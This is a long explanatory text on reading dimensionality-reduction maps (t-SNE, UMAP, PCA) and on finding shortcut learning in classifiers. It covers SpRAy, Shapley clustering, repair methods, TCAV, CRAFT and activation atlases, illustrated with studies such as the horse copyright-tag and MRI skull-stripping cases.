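Adding a single point to a dataset can also make groups disappear from a t-SNE map. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two groups in a sample of 400 points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions. When one point was added at the average of the whole dataset, the map no longer showed the groups. The same addition hardly changed a PCA map.

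The added point had this effect because, in high dimensions, the average is closer to most cases than they are to each other. If each of 2,000 features varies independently with a variance of 1, two cases are typically about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the average. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most cases and takes much of the probability that previously connected members of the same cluster. An analyst could cause this by accident, for instance by adding an average activation vector to the map as a reference. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

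### Extreme outliers

t-SNE guarantees every case some influence on the layout, and this prevents it from showing how extreme an outlier is. Each case's probabilities of picking a neighbour add up to 1 however far away the neighbours are, so its share of the total similarity is at least 1/(2n). If t-SNE drew the case very far from all the others, its similarity on the page would fall below that share and the algorithm would pull it back.

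Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the greatest distance among those other points. They proved that this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on a t-SNE map of a large dataset, however large the ratio is in the original data. In their experiments, it rarely exceeded 0.2. They also mapped 5,050 records from a financial fraud dataset, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent cases apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE often puts outliers at the edges of clusters, while UMAP tended to put them inside, where they are even harder to notice.

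### Why a page can't preserve every neighbourhood

A better algorithm could avoid some of these faults, but for most large datasets no algorithm can preserve all the neighbours in two dimensions. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represent a dataset as a graph with an edge between each pair of neighbours. A faithful map would place neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. They prove that for almost all graphs of n cases, the number of dimensions such a map needs grows with the logarithm of n. This remains true if the map may mix neighbours and non-neighbours to a limited degree, and even if the graph has clear clusters.

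The difficulty arises when a case has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. On a page, at most five points can lie within a distance r of a central point while staying more than r from one another. If a case has six such neighbours, the map must either place one of them too far from the case or place two of them close enough together to look like neighbours.

"Almost all graphs" here means graphs picked at random, in which a case is typically a neighbour of about half the others. Real data are more regular. Snoeck and colleagues found that when every case has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension still typically grows, but a little more slowly. Their explicit formula is weak for ordinary numbers of cases, since with a sharp cut-off it rules out a two-dimensional map only above about a million cases. An older result they cite for ordinary straight-line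 distance is much stronger. It shows that nearly all graphs of n cases, where n is at least 37, need at least n/15 dimensions, which is 10 for 150 cases. An analyst still has to measure how many neighbours a particular map gets wrong, because none of these results gives that number.

### The case for using maps anyway

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that t-SNE will separate clusters on the map if they are roughly round and far enough apart in the data. Real data may not meet these conditions, and they cite a study of well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to show as clusters even after reasonable tuning. Their own results concern the reverse question of whether clusters on the map mean there are clusters in the data.

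t-SNE ignores any constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful. Suppose two groups of inputs differ in a few features, while thousands of other features contain independent noise. The noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which pushes the silhouette score towards zero without removing the groups. If the 99 in the four-point example came from such noise, the t-SNE map would have recovered the real pairs. So t-SNE may correctly show that groups exist even though it exaggerates how far apart they are.

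Most defenders of these maps recommend using them to explore data and another method to confirm the findings. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, says that UMAP offers a glimpse of how many cell types there are, but that the distances between them are meaningless. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises validating any insight from UMAP with experiments. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration.

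Publishing a map is riskier than using one to explore data, because readers usually see one finished picture and can't explore the data themselves. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) describes a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers. The map coloured people by the race they reported and seemed to show clearly defined clusters. Critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

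### How researchers read maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The text compared clusters on the map in 46 papers, gave meaning to regions, axes or directions in 34, and related positions to another variable, usually shown by colour, in 29. Only 5 papers discussed outliers.

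These counts may include valid readings, because most of the papers used PCA, which supports some of them. But Cashman and colleagues also found that unsupported readings were common. Researchers interpreted the distance between clusters on maps that don't preserve it, and drew axes labelled "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" with grid lines, as if the coordinates measured something. Some ran statistical tests on the reduced data. Papers usually named their software but left out settings such as perplexity, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had picked the map that best suited their hypothesis.

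Cashman and colleagues also list unsuitable choices of method, above all the wide use of PCA to find clusters. User studies support using t-SNE and UMAP for that task. Yet they urge designers of visualisation software to consider PCA more often, because scientists want to interpret distances and directions. Both recommendations make sense, since a method that reveals groups well may not show well how the groups relate.

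In these papers, researchers most often used a map to confirm something they already suspected, such as that a new instrument can tell types of honey apart. A map is a poor test of this because it discards information. In one of the papers, PCA could not clearly separate three species of turmeric, but a method that used the species labels could. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the original columns instead. Its accuracy on new cases directly measures how well the groups can be told apart.

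*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, it rates t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or clusters, the separation of labelled classes, or the density of clusters. Some researchers interviewed for the review regarded the two methods as "immune to criticism".

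The rating for outliers seems to contradict Bergam and colleagues because the two papers use the word differently. Jeon and colleagues include deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster in their definition of outlier identification, for example to find cases with doubtful labels. A map that preserves neighbours can help with that. Bergam and colleagues mean cases that are far from everything else, such as the fraudulent records, and their evidence is more relevant to those cases.

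### Measuring a map's errors

Trustworthiness and continuity both check neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when the map places cases close together that are not close in the data, and continuity falls when the map separates real neighbours. For n cases with k neighbours each,

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

where the inner sum covers every case j that is among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the data, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank by distance from i in the data. Continuity swaps the roles of the map and the data. Both equal 1 if there are no errors.

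With 10 cases and k = 2, suppose the map's only error is to give one case a false neighbour that ranks seventh in the original data. The penalty is 7 − 2 = 5, and trustworthiness is 1 − 5/130 = 0.96. This score is high even though one of that case's two neighbours is wrong, so it is worth colouring each point by its own error as well as reporting the overall score.

These measures can't detect exaggerated clusters, because they use only the order of distances. The distances between the impostor cells have the same order as those between the real ones, so a given map gets the same scores for both datasets. Stress, which compares the sizes of the distances, can reveal the difference. But van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, point out that a stress of 0.2 means little by itself, and they consider such measures more useful for comparing maps than for judging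 one.

Precision and recall are easier to interpret. Precision is the share of a case's neighbours on the map that are also its neighbours in the data. Recall is the share of its neighbours in the data that are also its neighbours on the map. If a case has 10 neighbours in the data and 8 on the map, with 6 in common, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues use a different version to find out why an expected cluster is missing. The analyst can examine the neighbour links that t-SNE and UMAP compute before placing any points.

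- Precision is the weight of a case's links to cases with the same label, divided by the weight of all its links.
- Recall measures how much of its class the case is linked to.

If a photograph of a cat has links of 0.9 and 0.6 to other cats and 0.5 to a dog, its precision, the share of its total link weight that goes to other cats, is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. If few links join cats to other cats, we can't expect the map to group them, and the cause is the data or a setting such as perplexity. If the links separate cats from dogs but the map doesn't, the error arose when the points were placed. Precision alone favours very small neighbourhoods, so the analyst also needs recall.

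### Repeating the map, with and without noise

Repeated runs show which features of a map depend on chance. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and aligned the results. Stability varied widely. For one artificial dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could have reported different counts.

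A map that barely changes between runs can also mislead. UMAP runs on the same sample from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, gave nearly identical maps, all with the same false dense and sparse patches. UMAP was fitting the sample's random irregularities, which were the same in every run.

To expose false patterns in a map, Nylund and colleagues change the data slightly before each run, either adding noise or leaving out some cases. They then place each point at its median position across the runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure with little effect on the usual quality measures. Larger changes tended to improve the overall arrangement but made local neighbourhoods less accurate.

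The researchers also tried five ways of drawing how points' positions vary between runs. One surrounds each point with an ellipse covering most of its positions, so a cluster with small ellipses is more stable than one with large ones. Another shows several runs side by side, which makes it easier to see a cluster split or merge but harder to follow individual points. The researchers haven't yet tested which of the five helps readers most.

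### Confirming a cluster in the original data

Once a group has survived these checks, the analyst should test it on the original vectors, by seeing whether a clustering algorithm finds roughly the same group and by computing the group's silhouette score. As the example with noise showed, a low score doesn't prove that a group is false, so the score needs a comparison. The analyst can simulate datasets with the same averages and covariances but no clusters, map each with the same settings, and score the most striking group in the same way. If the simulated groups usually score as well as the real one, the map provides little evidence of a cluster.

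Testing whether a group's members differ from the other cases on some feature is circular if that feature helped to form the group. For example, if a single feature follows a bell curve and the cases are split at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. That difference is highly significant in any large sample, although there is only one population. Repeating the test on new cases doesn't help if the same feature decides which half they belong to. Cashman and colleagues point to specialised tests from biostatistics that correct for using the same data both to form the groups and to compare them.

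Information that wasn't used to make the map is better evidence. For a map of activation vectors, the analyst may only need to look at the inputs, as with the cat and dog photographs, where the mixed clusters contained pictures with fences. The analyst can then collect new photographs with and without fences and check whether they appear where expected on the map.

### What can be read from the picture

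A cluster's size and density on a t-SNE or UMAP map may not reflect how spread out it is in the original data. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE gives its points Gaussian curves about ten times as wide. The neighbour probabilities within the two clusters are then the same, so the clusters can end up the same size on the map. UMAP also adjusts for local spacing. The variants den-SNE and densMAP try to preserve density and are a better choice when it matters.

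| On the map | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | The cases may differ along a direction the map dropped | The cases are probably neighbours, if precision is high |
| A long distance | The cases are at least that far apart in the scaled data | The cases are probably not near neighbours, if recall is high; the length itself is not a measurement |
| A gap between groups | The data have a gap along a direction shown, possibly by chance | There may be separate groups, but the gap's width doesn't show how separate |
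| No gap | Groups may still differ along a dropped direction | Groups may still exist |
| A large group | The group is spread out along the directions shown | The group may have many members; its size doesn't show how varied they are |
| A dense patch | Different cases may overlap because the map dropped a direction | The patch may reflect the settings or chance |
| No isolated points | An outlier may lie along a dropped direction | The data may still contain extreme outliers |

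## Grouping many explanations to find faults in a model

An analyst reading heatmaps one at a time could easily have missed the fences that the map of cat and dog photographs revealed. If a model uses a shortcut for 1% of its inputs, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 61% chance of seeing no example of it. Anyone who sees one may dismiss it, because a bright patch in the corner of one heatmap means little until the same patch appears in dozens of others.

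Anders, Weber and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020) that this kind of reading also depends on how observant the examiner is. Methods that measure a model's response to a chosen concept don't help at this stage, because someone first has to think of the concept. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use its name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

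### Spectral relevance analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small grid by adding up the scores in each cell. A small bright spot keeps its total score this way. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
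3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours. They set k to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about 6 for 400 heatmaps.
4. Write the links as a matrix W, with wᵢⱼ = 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise. Put each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L = D − W.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns the heatmaps to groups by their entries in the corresponding eigenvectors.
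6. Draw a t-SNE map of the heatmaps and look at examples from each group.

The eigenvalues can count groups because, for any list v with one number per heatmap,

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs. The result is zero only if linked heatmaps always have equal numbers. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, each part can have its own number, so L has two eigenvalues of zero. In real data a few links usually cross between groups, which makes the second eigenvalue small instead of zero.

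Suppose six heatmaps form two fully linked trios. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the trios changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.44 is positive for one trio and negative for the other. With many more links between the trios, the jump would disappear, and the analyst would have little basis for choosing a number of groups.

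Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, so that they could compare classes of different sizes. They drew their t-SNE maps from the same graph as the groups, so agreement between the maps and the groups is only weak confirmation. t-SNE also introduces distortions of its own.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The researchers tried SpRAy on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a neural network. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6% respectively, so one could not tell from these scores that they worked differently.

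For the neural network, the horse heatmaps formed one connected group. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in portrait-format images
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in landscape-format images.

The tag was a copyright notice near the bottom left of about a fifth of the horse images, which came from one online collection. It produced two groups, probably because it falls in different grid cells depending on the image's shape. The number of groups is therefore not a reliable count of distinct cues.

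Editing the images confirmed the fault. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Across the test set, that classifier detected a much larger share of the horses in images with the tag than in images without it.

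It was harder to tell whether the classifiers relied on hurdles. Both found more of the horses in images with hurdles, which could suggest that they did, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. Painting out the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

SpRAy can also indicate which classes to examine first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, and for the Fisher vector classifier "horse" came first and "boat" second. That classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

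The team already knew about the source tag from reading heatmaps, so finding it again was only modest evidence for SpRAy. The neural network's aeroplane class is a better test, because people had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed no problem with that one. SpRAy picked out a small group of aeroplane images whose heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

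To check, they made the images square in other ways. Mirroring the image, cropping it or padding it with a random colour all lowered the average aeroplane score for real aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, while sky-blue padding lowered it less than cropping did. In photographs of other things, a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, especially when the strips were at the top and bottom. Using several replacements mattered because each has side effects. For instance, cropping also enlarges whatever is in the middle. The shortcut was weaker than the source tag, since the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

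### Clustering Shapley values

The same idea works for tables of data, with a vector of Shapley values in place of each heatmap. Lin and Fukuyama simulated 1,500 points with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. A point usually belonged to class 1 if its first two features were both positive, to class 2 if both were negative, and to class 3 if their signs differed, which could happen in two ways.

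A UMAP plot of the raw features showed no groups, because the points fill their ten-dimensional box evenly. A plot of the Shapley vectors showed four main clusters, one each for classes 1 and 2 and two for class 3, for all three models tested: a decision tree, a collection of boosted trees and a neural network. The decision tree also produced many small clusters, because all the points that reach the same leaf get similar explanations. Some clusters therefore reflect the type of model rather than the data.

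Grouping worked less well on images. For a network that recognised 98% of handwritten digits, the Shapley vectors separated only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the rest overlapped. Lin and Fukuyama think this is because the same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images, so similar reasons produce dissimilar vectors. By the same logic, SpRAy on pixel heatmaps should be good at finding a tag that stays in one corner but poor at finding a logo whose position varies.

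Lin and Fukuyama also clustered the explanations of models that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from people with milder impairment or none. In the boosted trees, a clinical rating from interviews contributed more to the diagnosis in one cluster of patients, and a short test of mental function contributed more in another. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two clusters might benefit from different treatments, but this goes well beyond the evidence, because the clusters describe what influenced a model's output, not what caused the patients' illness. The neural network's explanations did not even separate the same subgroups.

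Clustering can also separate cases that have the same decisive reason. In the example credit model, with the population as baseline, refused applicants without high debt have the Shapley vector (0.22, −0.14), and those with high debt have (0.34, 0.14). A clustering algorithm would put them in two groups, although the lender refuses all of them because of a missed payment.

### Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease

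Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used SpRAy alongside a more direct test of which information a model needs. They took 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 people without the disease, matched by age and sex. Researchers commonly prepare such scans by skull-stripping, using software to remove everything except the brain. Tinauer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on whole scans, stripped scans, and black-and-white versions, which remove the contrast between grey and white matter but keep the shapes. They then tested the models on 759 scans from two Austrian studies.

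| Training images | Accuracy on scans from the original source | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, greyscale | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped, greyscale | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, high threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

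On the original source, removing the grey and white contrast made little difference, so the models could perform nearly as well using shape alone. The heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the brain, where the software had cut. On the Austrian scans, skull-stripping lost almost all of its advantage. The measured volume of the stripped brains differed systematically between the two sources, which may explain the drop.

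This is less clearly a shortcut than the horse example was. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use shrinkage as a marker, so the outline contains real medical information. High-threshold black-and-white scans of the whole head, without skull-stripping, also gave 78% accuracy on the original source. A more convincing objection is that the outline depends partly on the scanner and software, so a model that relies on it may not work in another hospital.

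### Small groups and complex cues

The horse images were a favourable case for SpRAy because the tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with a cue that matched the label in up to 98% of cases. The smallest groups, where relying on the cue led to the wrong label, had ten images each, eight for training and two for validation. On one dataset, the uncorrected model classified 97.5% of validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of images in a test set with equal groups.

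They used SpRAy to label each image by whether it contained the cue, and got usable labels for five of nine dataset versions. The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that were correctly placed there.

| Dataset version | Cue | Share correct, worst group | Share correct, best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | Background brightness | 82% | 100% |
| Squares, one small group | Background brightness | 98% | 100% |
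| Smiling faces, two small groups | Opacity of a watermark | 20% | 99% |
| Tissue samples, one small group | Colour cast from the hospital | 65% | 100% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% | 97% |

In the worst case, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. The watermark was in every picture and varied only in opacity, which makes it much harder to detect than a tag that is either present or absent. For hair colour, where the cue was gender, SpRAy gave no usable labels.

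Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so even in the successful cases Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps after trying many settings. The choice of network layer mattered most, and the best layer varied between datasets. Delzer and Bender also knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups, yet SpRAy is meant to help such people.

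In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planned. It grouped certain tissue images by a black bar across the picture and the hair images by background colour, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether either was a real shortcut.

### Comparing repairs

Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of correcting the models. They measured accuracy in each of four groups (each class with and without the cue) and averaged the results. The table shows the mean of these averages over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels.

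| Method | How it corrects the model | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups where it does badly | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the activation vectors | 77.6% | 74.3% |
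| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images that a teacher has labelled | 85.0% | Needs no group labels |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters each image until the model's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class has changed too. If only the cue has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This creates more of the rare cases that contradict the shortcut. The method performed best on six of the nine dataset versions. It made no difference on one version of the tissue data, and Delzer and Bender could not explain why.

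Its lead deserves some caution because Bender helped to invent the method, and the teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. A hospital would need an expert who could judge altered tissue images reliably. Deep feature reweighting was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the models had often memorised. Choosing the best settings for any method was partly luck, since a small group had only two validation images.

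### From a suspicious cluster to a confirmed fault

A cluster is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is faulty. For example, when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps from a network playing the video game Breakout, the groups matched phases of the game, as one would hope with a competent player. An analyst who finds a suspicious cluster can proceed as follows.

1. **Form a hypothesis.** Compare images inside the cluster with others of the same class, name the cue and predict the effect of changing it. If the tag makes the classifier say "horse", removing it should lower the horse score and adding it to a car should raise that score. Ask someone who knows the subject whether the cue is legitimate, as a shrunken brain may be.
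2. **Edit the input.** Remove the cue where it occurs and add it where it doesn't. Make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control, since any edit can disturb a model. If there are several ways to remove the cue, try more than one.
3. **Measure the change.** Record the average change in the score and the share of decisions that flip, for images inside and outside the cluster. A cue can be common and have little effect, or be rare and decide every case in which it appears.
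4. **Repair the model.** Changing the data is often simplest, for example by cropping out the tag or padding images differently, and then retraining. Anders and colleagues warn that deleting the affected images also discards useful features. They suggest adding the cue to every class instead, so that it no longer predicts the label. If full retraining costs too much, use one of the correction methods above.
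5. **Retest.** Repeat the edits on images that played no part in the repair, and report accuracy separately with and without the cue. Two images per group can only give 0%, 50% or 100%, so collect or make more if necessary. Run the clustering again too, because the repaired model may have switched to another shortcut.

The model's outputs are a better test of the repair than its new heatmaps. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that people can manipulate a model to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same.

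## Finding concepts inside large networks and language models

Grouping heatmaps works best for cues that stay in one place, but most of what a large network responds to can appear anywhere in an image, and a heatmap shows where a cue is without identifying it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. A heatmap did not explain the mistake, but an analysis of the network's activation vectors suggested that it had responded to dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and to something like the ski trousers of people clearing snow.

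Scores on single words have the same limitation. A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas needs the words "capital" and "Dallas" to answer "Austin", so both should get high scores. But the scores don't show whether the model first worked out that the state is Texas.

Activation vectors are a better place to look for such steps, because a network's later layers have already combined pixels or words into the quantities that determine the output. Each number in the vector comes from one neuron and is unlabelled, so an analyst has to find a meaningful direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and work out what it represents.

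### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which let an analyst define a concept by example. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation vectors at one layer.
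3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture x, with activation vector a(x), calculate the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the zebra score h rises as the activations move along v.
5. Report the TCAV score, the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.
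6. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and drop the concept if the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network, although nobody had trained it to recognise gender. They also trained networks on captioned pictures, with some of the captions wrong, then measured accuracy without captions to learn whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people tried to tell from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

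The example credit model shows what the score leaves out. A small network can compute the model's risk with three units: one equal to A, one equal to B, and a ReLU unit for A + B − 1, which is on only if both problems are present. The risk is 0.10 plus 0.20 times the first unit, 0.10 times the second and 0.30 times the third. The table gives the sensitivity of the risk to each concept for two ways of choosing a direction of length 1, counting the four kinds of applicant equally.

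| Concept | Classifier with the widest margin | Difference between group averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1 |
| High debt | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1 |

The first method ignores the unit that represents having both problems, because it can separate the groups without it. Debt has the smaller effect and never changes a decision, but both concepts get a perfect TCAV score because the score counts only the sign of each effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that counting only signs can also make the score highly variable. Averaging over many concept vectors reduces this variability, but takes more computation and gives underconfident scores.

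A classifier's direction can even be wrong in sign. Suppose one neuron carries the concept plus noise and a second carries only that noise. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second from the first, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). If the output depends only on the second neuron and rises with it, the concept has no effect on the output, yet every sensitivity is negative and the TCAV score is 0. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found in controlled experiments that the usual classifiers may produce arbitrary TCAV scores for similar reasons.

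A concept vector can also mean something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues show that a vector for "striped" may also encode "red", or represent stripes on the left of the image rather than stripes in general. In a skin cancer task, the choice of negative examples substantially changed what the vectors meant. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers, checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and looking at where in the image each one responds. An analyst can also make use of dependence on position by comparing vectors for stripes on the left and right to find out whether position affects the model's prediction of a class.

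### Splitting activations into parts

Concept vectors only answer questions someone thought to ask. Matrix factorisation looks for the concepts itself. CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues applied to the astronaut, takes all the images that a network assigns to one class, including the mistakes, and cuts them into crops. It puts the crops' activation vectors in the rows of a matrix A and solves

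minimise ½ |A − UWᵀ|², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a part, a direction that several crops share, and each row of U shows how much of each part one crop contains. For example, three neurons might have these activations.

| Crop | Activations | Amount of part 1 | Amount of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

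Part 1 is (2, 1, 0) and part 2 is (0, 1, 3). Because none of the numbers can be negative, the parts can't cancel each other out, which makes the result easier to read than PCA's. With 1,000 crops, 2,048 neurons and ten parts, the method replaces about two million numbers with about 30,000. It loses whatever the ten parts can't reproduce, and averaging the activations over each crop loses where in the crop they occurred.

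The analyst names a part by looking at the crops where it is strongest. For "chain saw", the parts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a part makes no sense, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not have merged the concepts yet. It then estimates how much each part affects the output, since a part that makes sense to people may not affect it. It also draws a heatmap for each part.

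Different factorisation methods find different parts. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial edge detectors that varied in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and non-negative factorisation recovered none of the three. Dey and colleagues judged success by eye, and they tested simple edge detectors rather than the late layers that CRAFT is meant for. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the parts found by one factorisation are the network's own concepts.

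The analyst also chooses the number of parts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found in human studies that explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful in practice.

### Images made from activations

Feature visualisation creates an image to show what a neuron or direction responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly uses gradients to change the pixels to increase the chosen activation. Unlike a collection of real photographs, the resulting image can separate what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside it.

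Without constraints, the method produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron but never occur in real life. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at each step suppresses these patterns. A stronger remedy is to use a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic, but then it may be unclear which model a detail came from.

A single image can also mislead. One neuron's image showed eyes, which suggested that the neuron detected dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images for it, some had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and also to a spoon of similar colour and texture.

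An activation atlas arranges such images on a map of a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through an image classifier and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to reduce the vectors, which can have 512 numbers, to two dimensions and drew a grid over the result. They then averaged the vectors in each cell and created an image for the average, labelled with the class it most supported. The atlas for a middle layer has regions of animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

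The atlas suggested faults that the researchers could test. An image that counted towards "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the model's answer to "great white shark". The researchers tried ten such additions on 1,000 photographs each, and the answer changed to the intended class in about two out of five cases. These tests are much stronger evidence than the layout of the atlas, which has all the weaknesses of a UMAP map.

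Averaging also loses information. If half the vectors in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the image shows their average, (0.5, 0.5), which no photograph produced. The grid size affects which details survive, and the same concept appears in unrelated positions in the atlases for two layers. Carter and colleagues also point out that an atlas can't show how the network combines directions.

### Single neurons or directions

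Many neurons have no single meaning, so researchers search for directions, even though visualising each neuron would be simpler. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over several neurons.

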